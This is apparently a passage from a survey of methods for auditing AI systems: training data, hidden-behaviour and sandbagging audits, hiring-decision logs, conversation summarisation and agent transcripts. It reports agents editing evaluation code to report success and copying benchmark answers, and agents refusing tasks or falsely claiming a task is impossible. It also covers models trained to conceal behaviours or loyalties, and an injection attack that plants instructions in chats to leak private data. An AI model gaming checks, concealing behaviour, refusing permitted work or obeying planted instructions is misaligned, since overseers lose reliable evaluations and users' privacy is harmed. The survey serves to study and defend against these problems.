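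The study had many audits but only 13 models, and 20 audits of one model reveal little about how the method would handle a new attack. The results can't be extended to pretraining data either. An AI can easily read a whole fine-tuning dataset, but a pretraining dataset may contain trillions of tokens. Egler and colleagues could also compare each model with an earlier version that they assumed was harmless, so any new fault had to come from the fine-tuning. An auditor of pretraining data has no earlier model for comparison.

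### Auditing a model without its training data

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar advantage for the dataset. They trained models to secretly favour a particular politician in certain situations. Auditors using five fixed sets of prompts detected this only after being told which politician to ask about, and even then rarely. An AI that read samples of the training conversations could pick out planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a small share of the data. The planted examples showed the harmful behaviour openly, which made them much easier to recognise than the number lists used in subliminal learning.

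In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing without training data on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained it not to admit this. They used four training methods for each behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

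With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another AI to write many varied passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. These rates can't be compared with those of Egler and colleagues. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the investigator could not wrongly flag a normal model, and it had ten chances to be right.

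An auditor can sometimes recover clues about the training data from the model itself. For example, an investigator rarely discovered by chatting with a model that it gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Another tool had the model write the user's messages as well as its own, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, a pattern from its training. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts for two of the four training methods.

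The success of this approach depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded over 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training.

White-box tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads. Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the investigator sometimes ignored or misunderstood it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". The results therefore partly reflect Claude Haiku's skill as an investigator rather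 than the value of the access.

Human auditors have had similar difficulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a team tried to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities, without knowing how the models had been trained. The team classified only one model correctly, then two once it could train the models itself.

### Trading access for more queries

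Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. "Data" here means the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor, not the audited model's training set, which the auditors never received. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing task. The researchers varied the size of the probe, the number of queries and how much of the model's internal activity the probe could see.

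The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\big|.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$, and $A$ is the person's group. On small classifiers built for the study, increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Access to internal activity reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

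The second task was to detect manipulated answers. A dishonest company might answer an auditor's query by running its model on a different input. The researchers simulated this by substituting an input that reversed the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same. A probe given only the predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. With full access to the model's internal layers, its average score across the other settings rose to about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The layer nearest the input was particularly useful, probably because it retained information about which input the model had actually received.

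The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, the models lied because the researchers who compiled the transcripts had told them to. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe could use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities, without internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
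| The internal layer nearest the output as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Deeper layers added little. The researchers had to run the stored transcripts through the models again to obtain the internal activity, so an auditor with only the transcripts could not have used this method.

The detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned features specific to lying under instruction. An auditor who relied on the first test's high scores could badly overestimate how well the detector would work on a model that lies for other reasons.

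### The dispute over sufficient access

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should receive at least black-box access. This access avoids the problem of underspecification, lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, and reveals little about the company's technology. Auditors can also reuse their tests after a developer changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough, because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. But they think auditors often don't need access to everything involved in training.

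They treat an audit as a statistical test to decide when further access is justified. A system $f$ complies with a rule if $g(f) \le 0$. For a rule that allows a fairness gap $\Delta$ of at most $\eta$, $g(f) = \Delta - \eta$. The auditor presumes either that the company complies or that it doesn't, chooses an acceptable rate of false accusations, and works out what evidence would be enough to overturn the presumption. A company presumed to comply benefits from revealing as little as possible, while one presumed not to comply has a reason to give the auditor more evidence.

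Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and detailed records of development, including training data, though these alone are not sufficient. The number of possible inputs is so large that a black-box auditor must guess which ones matter, so finding no failures is little evidence that none exist. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has suppressed. Auditors can use training records to help decide what to test and trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues warn that weak audits can create unjustified trust. They propose secure facilities and restricted remote access to reduce the risk of leaks.

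According to both papers, auditors sometimes need more than queries, but the papers differ on how much access auditors should normally have. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers still decided what access outsiders had to advanced systems and often limited it to queries.

The experiments support Cen and Alur on measuring a fairness gap, since outputs alone were nearly enough. But Cen and Alur also argue that, because an AI system is easy to query repeatedly, black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice. The test with manipulated answers shows that this guarantee requires some assurance that the company is returning the model's real answers.

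The study by Egler and colleagues supports giving auditors training records, because queries became much more useful when the auditor could read the dataset. It does not directly support white-box access, since the auditor never saw inside the models. Results from AuditBench suggest that current white-box tools may add little when an auditor is looking for an unknown behaviour. Results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that white-box tools can help a great deal when the auditor knows exactly what to detect.

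None of these experiments compared an auditor who had the dataset and query access with one who had the dataset and the weights. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with both the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. That result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

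## What do usage logs, decision records and agent transcripts show?

Once people start using a system, its operator can keep records of what it received and did. These logs are the best source for questions about what happened, because they come from the finished product. But they cover only the inputs people happened to supply. The largest logs are too long for anyone to read, so auditors work from counts or have AI models read them.

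### Hiring decisions in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the method in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors must use "historical data", meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. An employer may rely on test data, such as invented applications, only if there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

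The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the share of applicants who moved forward. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median. The impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

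Suppose an employer selected 200 of 400 applicants from one group and 60 of 200 from another. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The gap of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 12 to 28, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The city's method follows federal guidelines, which have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The city's rule requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

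One decision can greatly change the ratio for a small group. In an example from the rule, an employer selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave the group a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish its numbers.

The same example omits 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Cen and Alur point out that auditors are not allowed to fill such gaps by inferring a person's race or sex. An employer that never asked applicants for these details may therefore have too few usable records, even if it has thousands in total.

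### Why the ratio can't show equal treatment

Very different tools can produce the same impact ratio. One tool might select everyone with a certain certificate and ignore everything else. If 200 of the 400 people in the first group and 60 of the 200 in the second have the certificate, the impact ratio is 0.6. The ratio would also be 0.6 if 100 people in the second group had the certificate but the tool rejected 40 of them because of their names.

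If the records show who had the certificate, the auditor can compare applicants who had it and distinguish the two tools. But a real tool's output may depend on anything in a résumé, and two applicants almost never match in every respect except their group.

The ratio can also be 1 when the tool treats the groups unequally. If 140 people in the second group had the certificate and the tool rejected 40 of them because of their names, it would select 100 of 200, the same rate as in the first group.

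An auditor with access to the running tool could run a paired test by submitting the same application twice and changing only the name. Cen and Alur note that creating such test inputs requires at least the ability to query the tool. The rule allows auditors to do more than calculate the required ratios, but it doesn't require a paired test, and an employer with enough historical data can't substitute a paired test for the ratios.

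The records may not separate the tool's decisions from a recruiter's. One example in the rule counts the applicants whom an employer selected for interview after using a tool, and a recruiter may have made some of those choices. Cen and Alur found it unclear whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, and the resulting ratio may not describe any one of them.

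One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the method "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group" and argued that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid. This is a fair criticism of the ratio as proof of bias, but the ratio is still useful for screening. A ratio of 0.6 gives an employer good reason to find out what the tool is responding to, and no single applicant could have discovered the gap.

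The law's effect also depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Summarising a million conversations

Hiring records usually have fixed fields that an auditor can count. Chat logs are free text, and many contain private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without having people read them. It works in six steps:

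1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and records features such as its language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program clusters the summaries of users' requests by content, as auditors do with training data. Its algorithm, k-means, works on a list of numbers for each summary. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
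3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks these descriptions and removes any cluster whose description reveals private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to narrower topics.

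To test the process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It scored 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Claude wrote each of these conversations to fit a category, which probably makes them easier to sort than real ones. When reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were summaries that left out some of the topics in a long conversation.

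The researchers also had a model look for private information in 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but none in the cluster descriptions that analysts see.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million Claude conversations from 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education were also common. These figures are old and cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude's website, not business customers. The researchers also analysed two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each of the three datasets. But WildChat had many requests for prompts to use with image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what a model could or would do. A usage study of one product is therefore a poor guide to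 how people use AI in general.

Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that nobody would notice in a single one. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and banned them.

Anthropic also used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. From the disagreements, the researchers found that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of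 sexually explicit text. These findings depend on Claude's ratings being correct. In a separate check, the ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of 200 conversations.

### How rare events disappear

Suppose ten people in a million conversations ask for help with the same poison, and the minimum cluster size is 50. The analyst never learns about those ten requests. If the algorithm puts them in their own cluster, Clio discards it. If it groups them with 5,000 ordinary chemistry questions, the model that writes the cluster's description reads only a sample and describes what most of the conversations have in common.

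Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. These staff can see small clusters, but an unusual conversation can still get lost in a large one. An outside researcher who receives only the published descriptions can't see the small clusters and can also miss unusual conversations in the large ones.

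Even with better clustering, the logs can't establish what a user intended, whether the user took the rest of the task to another company's chatbot, or what the user did with the answer.

### Getting private details out of the summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that gets past all of Clio's privacy layers. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their diagnosis. The attacker writes chats that mention the same facts, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's conversation. These chats also contain instructions for Clio's models to keep the planted text intact and include the target's disease in the cluster description.

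The attacker submits one chat fewer than the minimum cluster size. Clio discards the cluster unless another conversation, such as the target's, is grouped with the planted chats and makes it just large enough to publish. The minimum is meant to hide individuals, but here it helps the attacker, because any published description must draw on someone else's conversation.

The researchers tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from WildChat. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and its high-confidence answers were almost never wrong. The attack worked on fewer targets when the collection of chats was larger. Against Anthropic's live system, an attacker might have to submit millions of conversations.

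Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible in practice, and said it was exploring better filters and restrictions on access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published cluster descriptions from their studies. Outside testers hired to check the system's privacy could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not consider an attacker, such as one of the researchers or an acquaintance, who knows how a study works and plants conversations for it. They think a privacy test should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

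The attack could also make log audits less accurate. Anyone who can write text that ends up in a log can include instructions for the model that will read it, and so might be able to change what the auditor sees.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler risk, that a summary might copy private text word for word. Mehta planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped the conversations into clusters and published a summary of each. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked at least one planted string from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta found no leaks after setting a minimum cluster size of 25 and filtering out email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns.

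The filter's patterns included ones designed to match the planted strings, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems. Mehta also tested a purpose-built system rather than Clio, which tells its models to leave out private details. In the experiment, setting a minimum cluster size to protect privacy reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Small clusters are the most likely to identify someone, but they are also where an auditor would look for unusual behaviour.

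### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers and outside evaluators often test AI agents on benchmarks that record only whether the agent completed each task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and collected findings from other evaluators. They list many ways in which a pass or fail can mislead:

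| What the transcripts showed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers | Too high |
| Coding agents found the later, corrected version of a program in its project history | Too high |
| Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success | Too high |
| Tool errors accounted for half or more of the failures in some evaluations | Too low |
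| An overly strict numerical check marked down Claude Opus 4.5 | Too low, by 17% |
| Agents refused tasks or quietly stopped working on them | Too low |
| Customer service agents refunded or charged more than double the right amount | The score does not show how costly the error was |

A transcript can often suggest a fix, but measuring the benefit requires running the agent again. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce noticed that a cybersecurity test lacked some software packages. Installing them raised performance by 10%.

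Kirgis and colleagues examined one benchmark closely. In τ-Bench Airline, made by the company Sierra, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times in a row, averaged over all tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeded in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, the estimate is

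$$\text{pass}^5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{5}\Big/\binom{n_i}{5}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time would score only about 59%.

The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often. They had two AI models read the transcripts, then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one, a customer's name in the task did not match the name in the database.

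Without those 25 tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents scored about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. If the researchers are right about the flaws, the original benchmark understated performance by nearly half. The higher average doesn't prove they are right, because removing low-scoring tasks raises an average even if the tasks are merely difficult. However, a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25, which gives the researchers' judgement some independent support. The agents' scores on repaired versions of the flawed tasks are still unknown, because finding them would mean running the agents again.

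The transcripts also showed a difference between two agents with roughly equal benchmark scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This would matter to an airline choosing between them, especially since real customers may push harder than simulated ones.

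### Seven steps for analysing transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general procedure. The team included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR, a non-profit evaluator. They illustrate the procedure with Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges on which their agents had done unexpectedly badly.

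1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had gone wrong with the evaluation.
2. Organise the logs in a database, and remove incomplete runs.
3. Explore the logs by reading some of them. The researchers noticed agents declining to take steps that they described as too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.
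4. Turn the general question into one with measurable signals, in this case how often the agents refused.
5. Develop a scanner, which is a program or an AI model that looks for those signals. The researchers had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against labels made by people. On 400 transcripts, it chose the right category 99.0% of the time.
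7. Use the results, for instance to rerun the tasks that agents refused or to compare models statistically.

During the validation in step 6, the researchers found that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible. The definitions did not cover this, so the researchers rewrote the category for indirect refusals to include it.

Dubois and colleagues advise checking transcripts the scanner didn't flag as well as those it did, to find what it misses. They also recommend making the scanner cite the passage that supports its answer, since models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. A scanner that works well with one model needs to be validated again if the auditor switches to another.

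The refusal scanner's accuracy does not predict how well models make harder judgements. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 flawed tasks and 9 sound ones. An auditor who relied on these flags would have reported 35 flawed tasks with GPT-5 or 33 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, when there were 25. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, so even an imperfect agent can read transcripts well. Their own figures suggest that the agent's flags still need checking.

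### Correcting a count for the reader's mistakes

Like a classifier searching a training set, an accurate reader can still raise mostly false flags when the behaviour is rare. An auditor who knows the reader's error rates can correct the count. Let $p$ be the true share of transcripts that contain the behaviour, $d$ the reader's detection rate (also called sensitivity) and $f$ its false positive rate (one minus the specificity). The share that the reader flags is

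$$q = dp + f(1-p).$$

Solving this for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% flags 1.5% of transcripts. Then

$$p = \frac{0.015-0.01}{0.95-0.01} \approx 0.0053,$$

or about 0.5%. In 100,000 transcripts, the reader would flag 1,500. About 505 of the flags would be correct and 995, or two-thirds, would be false. The reader would also miss about 27 real cases.

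The correction depends on an accurate estimate of $f$. If an auditor checks the reader on 400 transcripts known to be free of the behaviour and it wrongly flags four, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. In the example, the true rate would be 1.3% if $f$ were 0.3%, but every flag could be a mistake if $f$ were 1.5% or more. To count a rare behaviour, an auditor therefore needs to test the reader on thousands of clean transcripts or check the flags by hand.

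The auditor can often check the flags by hand. If the auditor reads 150 of the 1,500 flagged transcripts and finds 50 real cases, about a third of the flags are correct, which implies around 500 real cases. The auditor must then estimate how many cases are among the 98,500 transcripts that the reader did not flag. As with training data, a random sample reveals little about rare cases. Even if the auditor sampled 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts and found no cases, the reader could still have missed almost 100.

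When an auditor only needs to find examples, such as dangerous incidents, false flags add reading time but do little other harm. Kirgis and colleagues recommend focusing on reducing missed cases in such searches. For counts and comparisons, auditors need to pay attention to both kinds of error.

Comparisons between models can be wrong even when the same reader checks both. Suppose it flags 1.5% of one model's transcripts and 2% of another's. If the error rates above apply to both models, the true rates are about 0.5% and 1.1%, so the second model misbehaves about twice as often, although its transcripts are flagged only a third more often. But if the second model writes longer transcripts and the reader's false positive rate on them is 1.5%, the two models misbehave at about the same rate. The auditor has to measure the reader's errors separately for each model to tell these cases apart.

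## Can old logs show how a different system would have performed?

An operator with logs from one system may want to know how a different system would have handled the same cases. This is a question of the fifth kind, about what would have happened otherwise. It is difficult to answer because a log contains results only for the actions the old system took. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) gives the example of a system that picks one of several prompts to generate a sentence for each user. The log records how the user responded to that sentence, but not how the same user would have responded to sentences generated from the other prompts.

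### Loans and bail

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank lends to 600, and 540 repay. The share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere from 54%, if everyone the bank refused would have defaulted, to 94%, if they would all have repaid. A million applications in the same proportions wouldn't narrow the range. Similarly, an auditor can calculate impact ratios from hiring logs but can't see how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

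*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have noticed things nobody recorded, such as the defendant's behavior in court. An algorithm's error rate on released defendants may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on all defendants.

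Their method, called contraction, makes use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It assumes that the court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants. For example:

1. The most lenient judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants.
2. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk.
3. To test the algorithm at a release rate of 80%, the auditor removes the 100 it ranks as riskiest.
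4. The auditor counts how many of the remaining 800 failed to return, and compares the result with that of judges who released 80% of their defendants.

The court knows what happened to all 800. But the method can't test an algorithm that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge did so. It also assumes that the algorithm would have detained the 100 people this judge detained, so the method is less reliable when the algorithm and the judge disagree about who is dangerous.

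Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used differences between New York City's bail judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if all defendants were released. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to this overall rate. No judge is that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated from the judges they could observe. Their estimate therefore depends on whether the pattern among those judges continues at higher release rates.

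Auditors can conclude less from logs when cases were not assigned at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when judges know things the records omit. An exact answer requires that the recorded facts account for any link between release and misconduct, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second requirement is rarely reasonable, because outcomes are never observed for people whom decision-makers find easy to refuse.

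### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation is a more general way to estimate one system's performance from another's logs. A "policy" here is the rule a system uses to choose an action, and it may involve chance. Let $x$ be what the system knows about a case, $a$ the action it takes and $r$ the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The old system chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ and the new one with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. The new system's average result would be

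$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over cases and $\mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]$ is the average result of taking action $a$ in case $x$. The log contains choices made with the old probabilities, so the next step is to multiply and divide by $\pi_0$:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, a]\Big].$$

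This is now an average over the old system's choices, with each result multiplied by a weight. For $n$ logged choices, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the result of the $i$-th choice, and its weight $w_i$ is the new system's probability of making that choice divided by the old system's. A choice counts for more if the new system would make it more often than the old one did. The method is called inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the old system's probability of making the choice. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

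Suppose a log records 1,000 choices between actions A and B. The old system chose A 90% of the time, regardless of the case, and the new system would choose A 10% of the time.

| Action | Times chosen | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 630 |

The weighted successes add up to 680, so the estimated success rate is 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the old system. But most of this estimate comes from only 100 choices. A standard measure of how much information is left after weighting is the effective sample size:

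$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900/81 + 100 \times 81} \approx 123.$$

With 123 observations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.76. Trying the new system on 1,000 fresh cases would narrow it to about 0.65 to 0.71.

### When the weights can be trusted

To calculate the weights, an auditor needs the probability of each logged choice. Many logs contain only the choice, so the auditor has to estimate its probability from other cases, which adds another source of error.

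The method also fails if something missing from the log affected both the choice and the result. Suppose half of the 1,000 cases were easy and half were hard, and the log doesn't record which. Action A succeeds half the time on both kinds, while B succeeds 70% of the time on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. If a member of staff had restricted B to easy cases, the log would look the same, and the estimate would still be 0.68. But the new system would use B on hard cases too, and its real success rate would be $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.50$, slightly worse than the old system's.

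The last condition is overlap, which means that the old system sometimes did what the new one would do in the same kind of case. Suppose the old system always chose A, which succeeded 50% of the time, and the new system would choose B 90% of the time and A otherwise. The new system would succeed 95% of the time if B always works, but only 5% if B never works. The old system's log would be the same in both situations, so no calculation on it could tell them apart, however long the log. The weighting formula would return 0.05 without any warning, as though B always failed.

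Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, note that many real logs lack overlap, especially when a system has many possible actions. An auditor can restrict the evaluation to actions that appear in the log, which answers a narrower question, or predict the missing results from other cases, which is only as good as the prediction. An operator who plans ahead can have the system choose at random in a small share of cases, though this may be unacceptable if some actions are dangerous.

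### Why overlap is rare in free text

For a language model, the action is the whole answer. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models multiply. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 10% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, which would outweigh everything else in the log.

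*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's probability of writing an answer to competition mathematics problems with and without feedback on an earlier attempt. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities averaged 0.13 per token, which corresponds to a difference of about 14%. For whole answers it averaged 142, which corresponds to a ratio of more than $10^{61}$.

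Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether logs could be used to rank language models. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and treated answers from Llama 3.3 70B as the log. The systems they evaluated included a larger model, the same model with a different system prompt, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. For these three, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log, or about 20 to 35 answers. For an identical copy of the original model, it was 26% when it should have been 100%, which suggests the recorded probabilities were unreliable too.

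Using only the logs, the standard weighting method ordered pairs of systems correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then smoothed the weights, raising the effective sample size above 80%, but the ranking was still right only 47% of the time because smoothing could not supply the kinds of answer missing from the logs. When they instead had each system write new answers and a cheap AI judge score them, the ranking was right 94% of the time. They corrected the judge's scores using a small set of ratings from GPT-5, which also served as the standard for the correct order. Without the correction, the ranking was still right 91% of the time.

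Old logs are more useful if the auditor evaluates a small set of choices instead of the full text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated only which tool and style an AI health coach chose at each turn. It used classifiers to estimate the old system's probabilities and capped the weights at 50 to stop a few unusual cases from dominating. It did not claim to measure the long-term effect of changing the coach's choices.

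### Giving old messages to a new model

An auditor who can run the new model can take the users' messages from the log and have the model answer them. This provides realistic inputs that the auditor did not have to invent, but it is no longer a log audit. The aim is to estimate how often something happens across many ordinary conversations, unlike when investigators restart a model from the transcript of a single incident.

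The new model's reply to the first message is informative because the user wrote that message before any model had answered. The next logged message, however, is a response to the old model. Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea, the old model suggests an omelette, and the user replies, "I'm out of eggs. What else could I use?" If the new model suggested lentil soup, the question about eggs makes no sense. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays users' messages to study how a model's earlier replies affect later ones, so it excludes any effect that depends on users changing what they say.

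*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's results change when it is given user messages from another model's conversation. In the benchmark, an AI plays a user whose demands develop over a conversation. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet project grows into a large business system, and the model has to recognise that the user's deadline is no longer realistic. The researchers chose scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, then gave each model the user messages from the other's conversation. The table shows how often a model's result changed to match the other model's original result.

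| What the model received | Fail became pass | Pass became fail | Change when reusing its own earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| The other model's whole conversation, up to the last reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

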